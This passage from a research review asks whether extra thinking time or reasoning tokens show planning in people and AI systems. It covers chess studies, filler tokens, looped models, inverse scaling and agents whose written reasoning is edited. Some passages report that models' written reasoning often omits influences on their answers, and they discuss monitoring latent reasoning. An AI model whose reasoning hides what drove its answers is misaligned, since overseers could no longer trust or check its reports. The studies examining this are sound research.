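*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* used a similar method on puzzles in which people collected gems, comparing their first attempts with the choices of eight artificial planners that looked from one to eight steps ahead. For each group of puzzles, the planner that best matched people was the shallowest one that could solve them. People apparently planned as far as a puzzle required and no further, so giving them more time on an easy puzzle would probably change nothing.

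### When people stop to think

A related line of research asks whether people think longer when thinking is worth more. Russek and colleagues (2022) estimated the value of computation in online chess positions. Their measure is

ΔU = U(m_c) − U(m_0),

where m_0 is the move that the chess engine Stockfish prefers after looking one step ahead, m_c is the move it prefers after searching to depth 15, and U is the estimated chance of winning after each move, judged by the deeper search. If both searches choose the same move, further thought is worth nothing. Players took longer over positions where ΔU was high, and the relationship was closer for stronger players.

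Kuperwajs and colleagues compared moves made in the same position with different amounts of time. They used two positions that came up repeatedly on the website Lichess, one with a value of computation of 0 and the other with a value of about 0.15, and collected over 12,000 moves in each. The players' initial clocks ranged from one minute to fifteen. With more time, players thought longer in both positions, but the increase was much steeper in the position where computation was valuable. Their moves improved only in that position, and the improvement soon levelled off.

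Weaker players gained most from the extra time, because the stronger ones already chose quite good moves at the fastest setting. Taken alone, this result favours the recognition theory, but it comes from only one position. Players also choose their own time settings on Lichess, so those who prefer one-minute games may differ from those who prefer fifteen-minute games. Stockfish's quick choice can also differ from a player's, since an expert may see the right move at a glance in a position where the engine needs a deep search.

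These results show that people spend their time where it is useful, but not what they do with it. The same is true of the Sokoban agents' pacing. Jensen and colleagues went further by comparing people with an agent that is designed to run simulations when it pauses.

Researchers recruited 94 people to find a hidden goal in a 4 × 4 maze and then return to it from random starting points as often as possible in 20 seconds. The walls and the goal changed from one episode to the next. To separate thinking time from the time it takes to see the screen and press a key, they also ran episodes in which the screen showed the best route, and estimated each person's delay from those response times. People thought longer when they were further from the goal and before their first move from a new starting point.

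Instead of moving, the agent could imagine a sequence of up to eight moves in its learned model of the maze. The researchers set a move to take 400 milliseconds and an imagined sequence to take 120, so imagining a route was worthwhile if it saved more than about a third of a move on average. After training, the agent imagined a route on about 30% of its steps, and was more likely to do so in situations where people thought longest. This correlation remained after the researchers accounted for distance to the goal.

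That is reasonable evidence that people and the agent allocate time by similar principles. It is weaker evidence that people run the same kind of simulation when they pause, because another method of finding routes might also take longest in those situations. People and the agent also learned differently, since the agent needed eight million training episodes while people understood the task from written instructions.

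### Asking the players

Players can report what they are considering, which gives researchers evidence that clock times don't provide. In an experiment that Vidulich and Tsang describe, Moxley and colleagues gave players five minutes to find the best move in each position and asked them to think aloud. They compared the first move each player mentioned with the move the player finally chose. Both stronger players (average rating 2194) and weaker ones (average 1836) improved on their first idea, especially in difficult positions. The stronger players kept their first move 73% of the time in easy positions but only 22% of the time in difficult ones. A player can reject a move before mentioning it, so the reports may be incomplete, but they show that players replaced one candidate move with another as they thought.

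Researchers can also give people the rules of a new game and question them before they have formed habits. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, invented 121 board games related to tic-tac-toe and asked 238 people to judge from the rules alone how likely each game was to end in a draw or a win for the first player. They compared the answers with several models. The model that matched best looks one move ahead, scores each move by how far it advances the player's own line or blocks the opponent's, and picks among the moves with some randomness. To judge a game, it simulates about six games against itself.

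This model explained 81% of the variance in people's judgements, about as much as the consistency of the data allowed. A version that searched about five moves deep explained 65%, and random play explained 47%. People seem to use a model of a new game immediately but search it only shallowly. Some of their judgements could come from experience with similar games. However, completing a line loses in some of the new games, so habits from tic-tac-toe would mislead them there.

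People can learn a new rule from a sentence, so a researcher can change what moves do and see immediately whether people choose differently. A researcher can't explain a new rule to a DRC agent this way.

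## Language models given more reasoning

A researcher can explain a new rule to a language model in a sentence, just as they could to a person. Language models also usually write out their reasoning before they answer or act, so a researcher can read and edit any predictions in it. This allows a more direct test of the prediction claim than was possible with the Sokoban agents. But language models can use extra computation in several ways, only some of which resemble a thinking step.

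### Four ways to add computation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

The most common way to give a language model more computation is to have it write more intermediate steps before its answer. Companies now offer this as a setting. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, the effort levels for OpenAI's reasoning models range from none to max, and Claude's range from low to max. The model can also answer the same question several times, with a vote or a checker choosing among the answers. An experimenter can insert filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer, so that the model makes more passes without writing any reasoning. A looped model passes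 the text through the same layers several times before choosing a token.

These methods differ in how many steps of computation they allow in sequence, with each step using the result of the one before. The table uses a model with 60 layers.

| Method | Longest chain | Comparison with a thinking step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens of written reasoning | Up to about 6,000 layers | Each pass builds on the last, but any chain longer than 60 layers has to run through the written text |
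| Five answers and a vote | No longer than for one answer | The answers don't build on each other |
| 100 filler tokens | 60 layers | The input adds no information, but the passes run side by side |
| Ten passes through the same 60 layers | 600 layers | The weights and the input stay the same while the hidden state changes, as in a DRC network |

Filler tokens give the model more room to compute things in parallel, but they don't lengthen its longest chain of computation, even though each one gets its own pass. This is because a layer can read what the layer below it computed for earlier tokens, but never what a higher layer computed.

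Voting is the least like a thinking step because it strengthens whatever the model already tends to answer. On a yes-or-no question, the majority of five independent answers is right 68% of the time if each answer is right 60% of the time, but only 32% if each is right 40%.

Looped models are the language models most similar to DRC networks. *LoopCD* (2026) describes their structure as p layers, then k layers repeated d times, then l layers, which gives a depth of p + kd + l with the weights of only p + k + l layers. Huginn, for example, has two layers, then four layers that it runs 32 times, then two more, which gives it a depth of 132 layers with the weights of eight. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) separates carry loops, which take in the prompt once and pass on only the hidden state, from re-read loops such as Huginn's. DRC networks receive the board again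 at every tick, so they belong with the re-read loops.

### Gains on questions without actions

Language models often gain from written reasoning on tasks that involve no actions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 the same questions from the American law school admission test with their thinking mode on and off. On a large set of practice questions, thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy from 95.5% to 98.8%. GPT-5 answered 38 questions correctly only with thinking and three only without it. Claude Opus 4 rose from 95.4% to 97.9%, with 33 questions correct only with thinking and seven only without it. Both ratios of gains to losses are higher than in Sokoban, where forced thinking steps led to about three newly solved levels for each newly failed one. Nearly all of Claude's gain came from logical reasoning, where its accuracy rose 3.9 points, compared with 0.2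 points in reading comprehension. A logic question may ask what would follow from a supposition, which is somewhat like prediction, but nothing the model does changes the situation in the question.

The gain varies widely between tasks and models. *Exstill* cites DeepSeek's figures for its V4.1-Flash model, whose average over eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 67.1% to 76.3% when its effort setting went from 25 to 100, using about 2.5 times as many output tokens. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found smaller gains on 85 questions that require a close look at an image, such as counting objects. GPT-5.5 went from 2.4% with no reasoning to 10.6% at its highest setting, at nearly a hundred times the cost. Claude Fable 5 did not improve even at 31 times the cost, and people did far better than any model. The researchers concluded that the models failed because they did not extract the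 right evidence from the picture, not because they took too few reasoning steps. Extra reasoning can therefore fail to help a system that starts from a wrong description of the situation, even if it reasons well.

Different models also gain different amounts from more reasoning on the same tasks. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests the scientific judgement of agents that run experiments, used a preregistered design to vary reasoning effort on 66 held-out tasks. The Claude 5.5 models' scores rose steeply with more reasoning. The scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma and Muse did not, and Qwen3.8 reasoned at length but scored low. The models reported intervals, and their interval scores on controls also improved, so the gain did not come from simply widening every interval. If a gain were a sign of planning, the newer Claude models would plan and Sonnet 4.5 would not. It seems more likely that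 training taught the models to use extra text to different degrees.

### Filler tokens as a control for computation

Written reasoning gives a model both more computation and the content of what it writes. Filler tokens add only the computation, so they are a useful control.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) recounts how the evidence on filler tokens changed. Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of commercial models with dots and found no benefit. Pfau and colleagues (2024) then showed that small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn to use filler tokens, but only after training on examples of reasoning that splits into parallel parts. This condition makes sense if filler lets a model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence. More recently, Greenblatt found that large models benefit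 without this training. On questions that chain three facts, adding 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

Brauer and colleagues repeated the experiment on two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had reinforcement learning for written reasoning. One task asked questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. DeepSeek V3 got 54% of these right without filler and about 72% with 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters. On three other tasks, both models gained:

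| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts, such as two atomic numbers | 21.1% to 24.1% | 27.3% to 35.6% |
| Give the last letter of a capital city's name | 61% to 70% | 69% to 75% |
| Solve a small system of equations | 31.1% to 61.0% | 18.4% to 36.4% |

Filler in scrambled order helped less, and filler placed before the question did not help, since the model has nothing to compute until it has read the question. Very long filler reduced the gain. Kimi K2.5, which was trained to reason in writing, also improved with filler when the researchers suppressed that reasoning, from 39% to 48% on adding two facts. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained only slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition.

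The researchers read the hidden values at the filler positions. When the model added two facts, the first appeared early in the filler, the second appeared later, and their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two facts were usually there but the sum was missing. To check that the model uses these values, the researchers copied the values from one question into another that differed only in the fact the model had to recall. The first question's answer then moved from about 96th to 11th place among the model's preferred outputs, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. So the filler affects the answer, though the swap usually did not replace it.

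When the model writes its reasoning, each intermediate result appears in its computation just before the model writes it down. With filler, the results appear across layers in the same order as in a single pass, but spread over more positions.

On these tasks, models gained up to 30 points from extra passes that had no written content and could not have predicted the effects of any action. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found gains of up to 12.4 points from filler on multiple-choice questions, mostly in smaller models. The choice of token matters, since more than 64 padding tokens, which normally just fill out short texts, severely harmed the performance of all but one model. Better performance with more computation is therefore very weak evidence that a language model plans.

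An experimenter could compare an agent's success with no reasoning, with written reasoning and with filler as a control. If filler helped as much as reasoning, the gain would not come from the text's content. If only reasoning helped, the cause could be either its content or the longer chain of computation that written reasoning allows, and the experimenter would have to edit the text to find out which.

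### Loops through the same layers

Running a model's layers repeatedly lengthens the chain of computation without producing text. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) compared a looped model, which runs k layers L times, with an ordinary model of k × L layers, which has L times as many weights. On several simple reasoning tasks, the looped model did about as well as the deeper model and much better than the same k layers run once. As general language models, looped models were worse at predicting text and memorising, but they reasoned nearly as well as the deeper model and sometimes better.

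The researchers describe the loops as generating "latent thoughts" that could in theory simulate written reasoning. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) similarly describes each pass as a non-verbal thought that refines the model's internal representation, which is close to a definition of iterative refinement. The passes help, but that doesn't show that each one performs a step of reasoning, such as recalling a fact or adding to one recalled in an earlier pass. The extra depth might just produce better features.

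To find out, a researcher has to read the hidden state after every pass, as Brauer and colleagues did for filler positions. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* does this with eight looped models. The paper notes that how the hidden state changes across passes was still largely unexplored, and that people may simply assume more passes improve the next token. If intermediate results appeared in order, pass by pass, that would be good evidence for the computation claim. It would not be evidence for or against the prediction claim, because a network that computes running sums of bits also produces its results in order.

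The released models are small, with 1 to 3.5 billion weights. *Solve the Loop* (2026) reports that training a recurrent model is often unstable and can take as much computation as training an ordinary model ten times its size. Most work on reasoning in language models therefore still concerns written text.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models get worse as they reason for longer. In the simplest task, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or pieces of computer code, and then asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two.

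They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they told the model how much to reason. In the natural version, they set no amount, sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length. With the probability statements, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90% in both versions as its reasoning got longer. With the code, its accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled version, while that of OpenAI's o3 improved. DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70% to 30% with five probability statements, but only in the natural version.

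The controlled version is closer to the thinking-time test because the experimenter sets the amount of computation. In the natural version, a model may write more because it has already made a mistake, so long answers would be wrong more often even if the length did no harm. R1's large drop appears only in the natural version, which fits this explanation.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours correlated most strongly with the real grades (0.73). As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. This shift mostly disappeared when the prompt included examples of real students with their grades. Claude's initial assumptions about what determines grades were better than those it reached after longer reasoning, much as a MuZero agent can play worse when it searches further with an inaccurate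 model of the game. But predicting grades involves no actions, and any procedure that keeps revising a good first answer would show the same decline. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

Accuracy can also decline with more reasoning on ordinary benchmarks. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) estimated the accuracy of six open models at successive points in their reasoning by repeatedly asking for an answer. Averaged over the benchmarks, the models' final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below their peak. Part of that gap is probably statistical, since the highest of many noisy measurements tends to overestimate the true value. Most later steps did not change accuracy, but among those that did, the share that lowered it grew as reasoning continued.

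A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes the usual pattern as a rise, a peak and a fall. It also reports that models tend to write very long reasoning for simple problems and too little for complex ones. They seem to match their thinking to the difficulty of the problem less well than the Sokoban agent, which mostly paced when its plan was poor.

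Researchers disagree about why accuracy falls. Wu and colleagues argue that each step may introduce an error, at a rate that depends on how hard the step is, so errors accumulate. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) contrasts this explanation with its own, which attributes the decline to the model's limited capacity to attend to earlier text. Neither explanation depends on whether the steps predict the effects of actions.

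Voting can lower accuracy too. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 lost 3.7% in accuracy when the researchers combined several samples, and it failed 23% of the easy problems that it had solved with one sample. The researchers suspect that it second-guesses correct first answers. It may have solved some of those problems by luck the first time, but luck would also have helped it later solve some problems that it first got wrong, so luck doesn't explain the overall loss.

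### Agents that choose when to plan

In all of these tasks the model only answers questions. An agent's actions change what happens next, so its reasoning before an action could include predicting the action's effects.

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, had Llama-3.3-70B play two games in text form. In one, the agent explored a graph but could see only the part near it. The other was Crafter, a grid-based survival game inspired by Minecraft. The researchers told the agent to write a plan before every move, every second move, every fourth move and so on, or never. Across 100 runs of each game, the agent did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency. When it planned before every move, it retraced its steps the most in the graph game, apparently because it kept changing its plan.

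They express the value of writing a new plan as

A_plan = E[V(c, p_new) − V(c, p_old)],

where c is everything the agent has seen so far, p_old and p_new are the existing plan and the new one, V is the expected future reward when following a plan, and E averages over the new plans that the agent might write. Planning is worthwhile when A_plan exceeds the cost of the tokens, the delay and the instability that comes from frequent changes. This is the same kind of trade-off that the Sokoban agent faces when it paces.

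The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to decide when to plan. It first imitated 1,024 Crafter games played by the larger model, plans included, and was then trained on reward, with a penalty for the tokens in each plan. It did better than a version that had learned from the same moves with the plans removed. It also earned slightly more reward than the untrained 70B model (0.387 against 0.379) while using 85% fewer tokens. Without the imitation stage, the small model did worse when it learned to plan than when it learned only to act.

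When the researchers raised the penalty for using tokens, the agent wrote fewer plans but lost little reward. They suggest that training had built the planning into its weights, just as MuZero's network learns from the results of its search. The plans may also have been less useful by then than they appeared.

### Robots that think before each task

In robotics, a language model that can read images often breaks an instruction into a sequence of skills, which a separate controller then carries out. *DIRECT* (Dao, Ganai and colleagues, 2026) compared such planners with and without written reasoning on VLABench, a set of simulated tasks such as tidying a bookshelf.

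| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning | Seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 31.6 | 48.3 | 1.9 and 120.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 27.2 | 46.1 | 2.1 and 24.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.2 | 64.2 | 1.9 and 15.9 |
| Gemini-ER 1.6 | 62.9 | 62.6 | 2.3 and 7.0 |

Reasoning helped the open models a lot on average, but the Qwen model without it matched or beat its reasoning counterpart on 44% of tasks. This figure is less striking than it sounds because it includes ties, and with average scores below 50, some of those ties are probably tasks that both versions failed. The two Qwen versions were also trained differently, so the amount of computation isn't the only difference between them. The stronger Gemini models gained either three points or nothing from reasoning.

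Reasoning helped most on tasks with unstated physical, spatial or semantic constraints. The researchers trained a small program to look at the scene and the instruction and choose between a planner that reasons and one that doesn't. With the Gemini 3 Flash pair, it scored 64.8, slightly more than always reasoning, in about half the time. So the tasks that benefit from reasoning can to some degree be recognised in advance. This would be expected if reasoning works out constraints that a quick answer misses, but also if it just corrects misreadings of unusual instructions.

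### Whole plans and next steps

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of planning. In one, the model writes a complete plan for a task in advance, including every tool it will use. In the other, the model sees the first part of an attempt, including the tools' results, and chooses the next one to three actions. Another language model judges whether the plan or the actions are correct.

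The researchers then let the models revise their first attempts. The models either criticised their own plans or received comments from a critic, in both cases with a list of six common types of error.

| Model and task | First attempt | After self-revision | After a critic's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-241B, whole plans | 22.0% | 51.3% | 60.0% |
| InternVL3.5-241B, next steps | 79.3% | 72.0% | 81.3% |
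| Qwen3VL-235B, whole plans | 29.3% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3VL-235B, next steps | 78.0% | 74.0% | 83.3% |

The models had less room to improve on next steps, but this explains only part of the difference. With a critic, InternVL corrected about half of its failures on whole plans and a tenth of its failures on next steps. In the next-steps task, the model already has the results of its earlier actions, so it has less to predict. The contrast fits the idea that extra computation helps most when the model has to predict consequences. It also fits a simpler explanation, that long plans contain more mistakes that a second reading can catch, such as a forgotten requirement.

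The critic and the list of errors also supply information, which a thinking step never does. When models revised their own whole plans without the list, their scores changed by between −4.7 and +6.7 points, and five of the six improved. This is the fairest comparison with the thinking-time test, and the gains are about as large as those of the Sokoban agents. When models revised their own next steps, their scores fell in ten of twelve comparisons, counting versions with and without the list.

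Sun and colleagues also executed some of the plans on two sets of 200 tasks, with models revising their first drafts using comments from Gemini 3 Pro. Three models did better with the revised plans than with their drafts on both sets. GPT-4o's average reward on one set rose from 0.56 to 0.63, for instance, so the improvement was not limited to the judge's ratings.

Every model became less accurate when it had to name two future actions instead of one, and less accurate still when it had to name three. To choose a second action, the model has to predict what the first will return. The researchers conclude that current models are better at reacting to the latest result than at looking ahead.

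Some agents look ahead by design. The robot agent of Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Trials and Errors*, samples several candidate actions, has an evaluator model comment on each one and score it from 0 to 100, and carries out the action with the highest score. This is search one action deep, if the scores rest on predicted outcomes. The researchers warn that the evaluator may give a high score to an action that then fails for physical reasons it did not foresee. After acting, the agent therefore judges what happened and trains the evaluator and the action model on these judgements. The researchers found improvement only when the agent used both the scoring and this later correction.

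### Is a written prediction a model?

Suppose a household robot considers putting a pot on the lower shelf and writes that the pan would then not fit. Whatever produced this prediction counts as a model in the loose sense, but the robot is planning only if it chooses its action because of the prediction.

A model's written reasoning may not show what led to its answer. Brauer and colleagues cite a finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models often mention hints in the prompt that influenced their answers less than 20% of the time. The text can also help without being true. Hanna and Corrado's theory gives conditions under which training on reward produces thoughts, and they present evidence that open-source language models meet them. On that theory, a sentence about the pan might work like the letters in their grid experiment, by switching on a habit of careful packing.

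An experimenter would need two results to show that an agent consults a model. First, the predicted states should be correct more often than guesses based on how such tasks usually go, including when the prompt introduces a new rule. Second, editing a prediction should change the action as the edit implies. For example, if the experimenter edits the text to say that the pan will still fit, the robot should put the pot on the lower shelf, but changing the pot's colour in the text should not affect the action.

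*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) comes close to the second test. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, acted as agents that could move files. The researchers built pairs of histories that differed in whether a file was locked. When the models wrote their own reasoning, they never moved a locked file. The researchers then gave them the locked history together with reasoning written for the unlocked one. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104. When the file really was unlocked, they moved it about as often, in 45 and 41 pairs. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history altered whether the file moved in at most two pairs, so the written reasoning almost entirely determined the action.

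The researchers also edited only the sentences that state whether the file is locked. This shifted a measure of the model's internal estimate of the lock but changed the move in only one pair. The action therefore depended on the reasoning as a whole and hardly at all on its explicit statement about the world, which is evidence against the idea that these models read the state from their text and work out the action from it. However, the edit left the rest of the reasoning in place, presumably including any conclusion about what to do, and a model given contradictory text may follow that conclusion. A fairer test would edit the statement, delete everything after it and let the model write the rest. Because the lock is a fact about the present, even a positive result would have shown only that the agent tracks the state of its world, which is one part of predicting how an action will change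 it.

Two other studies replaced all of the reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) replaced an agent's reasoning with reasoning that led to a different action. The agent then gave that action a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original action 0.13 to 0.17. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases, so the disturbance alone does not explain the effect. The text had less influence as the agent came to prefer one action more strongly, which suggests that late parts of the reasoning often follow a decision the agent has already made.

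*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaced the reasoning of a driving agent with a fixed passage about a right-turn exit, and kept the images and instructions the same. The passage ends by stating the decision to turn right. An agent that obeyed it might only be copying the last line, so this kind of replacement can show that the text matters but not that the predictions in it do. The same limit applies to the Crafter agents of Paglieri and colleagues. These agents collected diamonds when a person wrote their plans, which they never did on their own, but a plan that tells the agent where to go gives it an instruction rather than a forecast to weigh.

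An agent could also ignore an edited prediction and still plan, because filler experiments show that large models can compute intermediate results without writing them down. This seems unlikely in the file experiment, since the models barely responded to the true history once the text was fixed. Larger models may differ, and an experimenter would have to apply the same edits to them with and without filler to find out how much they compute without writing it down.
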